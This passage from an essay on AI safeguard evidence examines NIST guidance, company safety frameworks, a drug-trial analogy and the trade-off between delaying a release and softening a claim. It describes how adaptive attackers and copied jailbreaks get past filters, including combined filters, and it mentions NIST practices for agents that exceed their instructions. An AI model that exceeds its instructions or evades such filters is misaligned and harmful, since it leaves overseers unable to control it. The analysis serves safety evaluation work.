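The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published voluntary guidelines on misuse. Their second draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), sets seven objectives, from identifying risks to disclosing how the developer manages them. It counts only the additional risk a model introduces, much as Clymer and colleagues subtract the harm that would happen without AI.

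The draft lets developers choose the practices they consider appropriate and doesn't claim that a reliable test exists. NIST says that safeguards are often brittle and that few techniques can show whether they are adequate under real conditions. It also warns that a cheap early test may suggest a danger that more realistic tests don't confirm, so there is good reason to confirm that a weakness is real before building a fix.

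Several newer NIST documents are still drafts. NIST sought comments until March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a guide to fixed tests that software can run. According to Executive Gov, a trade publication, the guide says such tests work best on structured, stable tasks and less well on tasks that change. That limit applies when an attacker adapts, because the task then changes.

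In November 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment until February 22. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", NIST's new term for AI.) Uplift is the extra ability people gain from using a model, so measuring it better would improve safety cases. NIST (2026) is also seeking comments on a taxonomy of attacks and mitigations, which it hopes will give later standards a common vocabulary.

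In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that it says supports continuously monitoring and updating AI security after release. In *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), NIST, NSA, CISA and two other federal agencies tell organizations to validate their monitors and to verify containment before restarting an AI agent after an incident. These practices are voluntary too, and they mainly concern agents that exceed their instructions during training or testing.

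Research offers little evidence that safeguards keep working in the field. *Clawed and Dangerous* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 papers related to the security of AI agents, including 11 on attacks, 12 on defenses and 10 on benchmarks, but only three audits and two papers on operations.

### How much have companies promised to prove?

Many leading AI companies publish safety frameworks, which are policies for managing catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., December 2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%.

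A framework that committed a company to proving its safeguards would pair each threshold for a model's danger with a threshold for the safeguards' effectiveness. If a model reached the first and its safeguards fell short of the second, the company would pause. The median score on the mitigations part of the assessment was 21%. Companies tended to promise to develop mitigations without specifying them, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for important actions.

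Every company also scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Without that definition, nobody can judge whether a safeguard is sufficient.

The scores measure written commitments, and a company may test more than it promises. Anthropic's published results for its classifiers are much more specific than words like "appropriate". The criteria also follow an earlier proposal that drew on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and three of the same researchers helped write it. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. But a company that copied the best practices found among the twelve companies would score 54%, three times the median, so the field's youth doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

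Vague promises may also be legally safer. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. A company is less likely to break a promise to consider something than a promise to keep attack success below 5%.

### What medicine offers

Kaur compares AI safety testing with the early days of drug approval, when people took a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. After failures such as thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects, regulators came to require larger trials, planned in advance, while still accepting small trials as evidence for limited claims.

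New drugs usually go through trials in phases. The first checks safety and dosage in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. Monitoring continues after approval. Explanatory trials measure efficacy, which is how well a treatment works under close control, while pragmatic trials measure effectiveness, which is how well it works in ordinary practice. Testing an AI mitigation with ideal information can show efficacy at most, so a developer who cites that test as evidence of protection is claiming effectiveness that the test didn't measure.

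A surrogate endpoint is a measurement that stands in for the outcome people care about, as blood pressure stands in for strokes. Kaur notes that a surrogate supports a claim about the real outcome only if it predicts that outcome in the population concerned. Irregular heartbeats after a heart attack turned out to be a poor surrogate for death in the late 1980s, when a large trial found that certain drugs suppressed them but increased deaths.

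Attack success on a benchmark is a proxy for harm. In the scam example, attack success fell by 80% on the 200 old attacks, while the number of scam messages found in the live trial fell by 60%. That number was itself a proxy for the amount of money stolen.

The comparison with drug trials fails because attackers can deliberately adapt to a fix. A drug that helps 80% of a representative group will probably help about 80% of similar patients next year, but if a filter stops 80% of attacks, attackers can study the other 20% and use only those. Bacteria that evolve resistance are the closest medical parallel, but they don't search for a drug's weakness on purpose, and a jailbreak posted online can work for thousands of people the same day.

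The product changes faster too. An approved drug keeps its formula, while the developer in Clymer and colleagues' example updates its classifiers every 24 hours, so a trial result may soon apply only to a version nobody uses. But a software company can repeat a trial every month and withdraw a bad update within minutes.

Some trials would also be unacceptable. The company in the scam example could leave half of its users without the new filter for a month, but nobody should do that with a filter against biological weapons. NIST recognizes that realistically imitating malicious actors can be too dangerous or unethical. For the worst harms, developers will have to rely on surrogates indefinitely, which is a reason to word their claims more cautiously.

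### Should the release wait, or only the claim?

Demanding all this evidence can delay useful fixes. Suppose criminals use a chatbot to write 1,000 scam messages a month, and a simple filter would stop 30% of them. If the company spends six months on adaptive tests before turning it on, the delay lets through 1,800 messages that the filter would have stopped. Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated thirteen image defenses, say they don't consider all the underlying techniques worthless. Clymer and colleagues worry that overly cautious evaluations amount to "crying wolf" and burden companies needlessly.

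Weak defenses can also be stronger in combination. If three filters each miss 40% of attacks and their mistakes are independent, only 6.4% of attacks get past all three. It is reasonable to hope for this against people who copy old jailbreaks, but the mistakes are no longer independent when someone tunes an attack to pass every filter at once. Nasr and colleagues' attacks did get past combined filters. Chen and colleagues suggest treating an AI agent like a partly trusted human assistant, whose employer limits what the assistant can do and prepares to recover from mistakes. A filter that sometimes fails is more useful in such a system because the system's safety depends less on it.

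Secrecy can also be reasonable. The UK institute accepts that developers needn't share commercially sensitive details with everyone, and it suggests publishing redacted justifications. A list of requests used to test a weapons filter could help an attacker. A company can still allow a strong test by showing its design to the testers without publishing it. The public can't then check the result, but an independent reviewer with full access can partly make up for that.

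One reply to the complaint about delay is that the company can turn on its filter now and wait for evidence before calling it a fix. Until then, it could say, "This blocks many copied scam requests. We haven't tested it against people who adapt." This reply is mostly right for a filter added to a product already in use, because the company gets the 30% reduction immediately and gives up only a stronger advertising claim. It should still measure false refusals first, because an overactive filter harms customers from its first day.

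The reply fails when a company uses the safeguard to justify a new risk. The developer in Clymer and colleagues' example doesn't release a model if its estimated risk, with safeguards, is above the limit. A company that released a more dangerous model behind an untested filter would be acting as though the filter worked, even if it described the filter modestly. The same is true of a company that gives an agent access to its email because it has installed a prompt-injection detector. In both cases the company can start using the safeguard at once, but it should hold back the dangerous model or the email access until there is evidence that the safeguard works.

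A claim about a fix also has to keep its limits when others repeat it. MITRE's catalog lists defensive distillation without a warning, although one had existed for ten years. A developer can't control what others write, but it can state the test condition, date and version in the same sentence as the result, so that they are included when someone copies the sentence.
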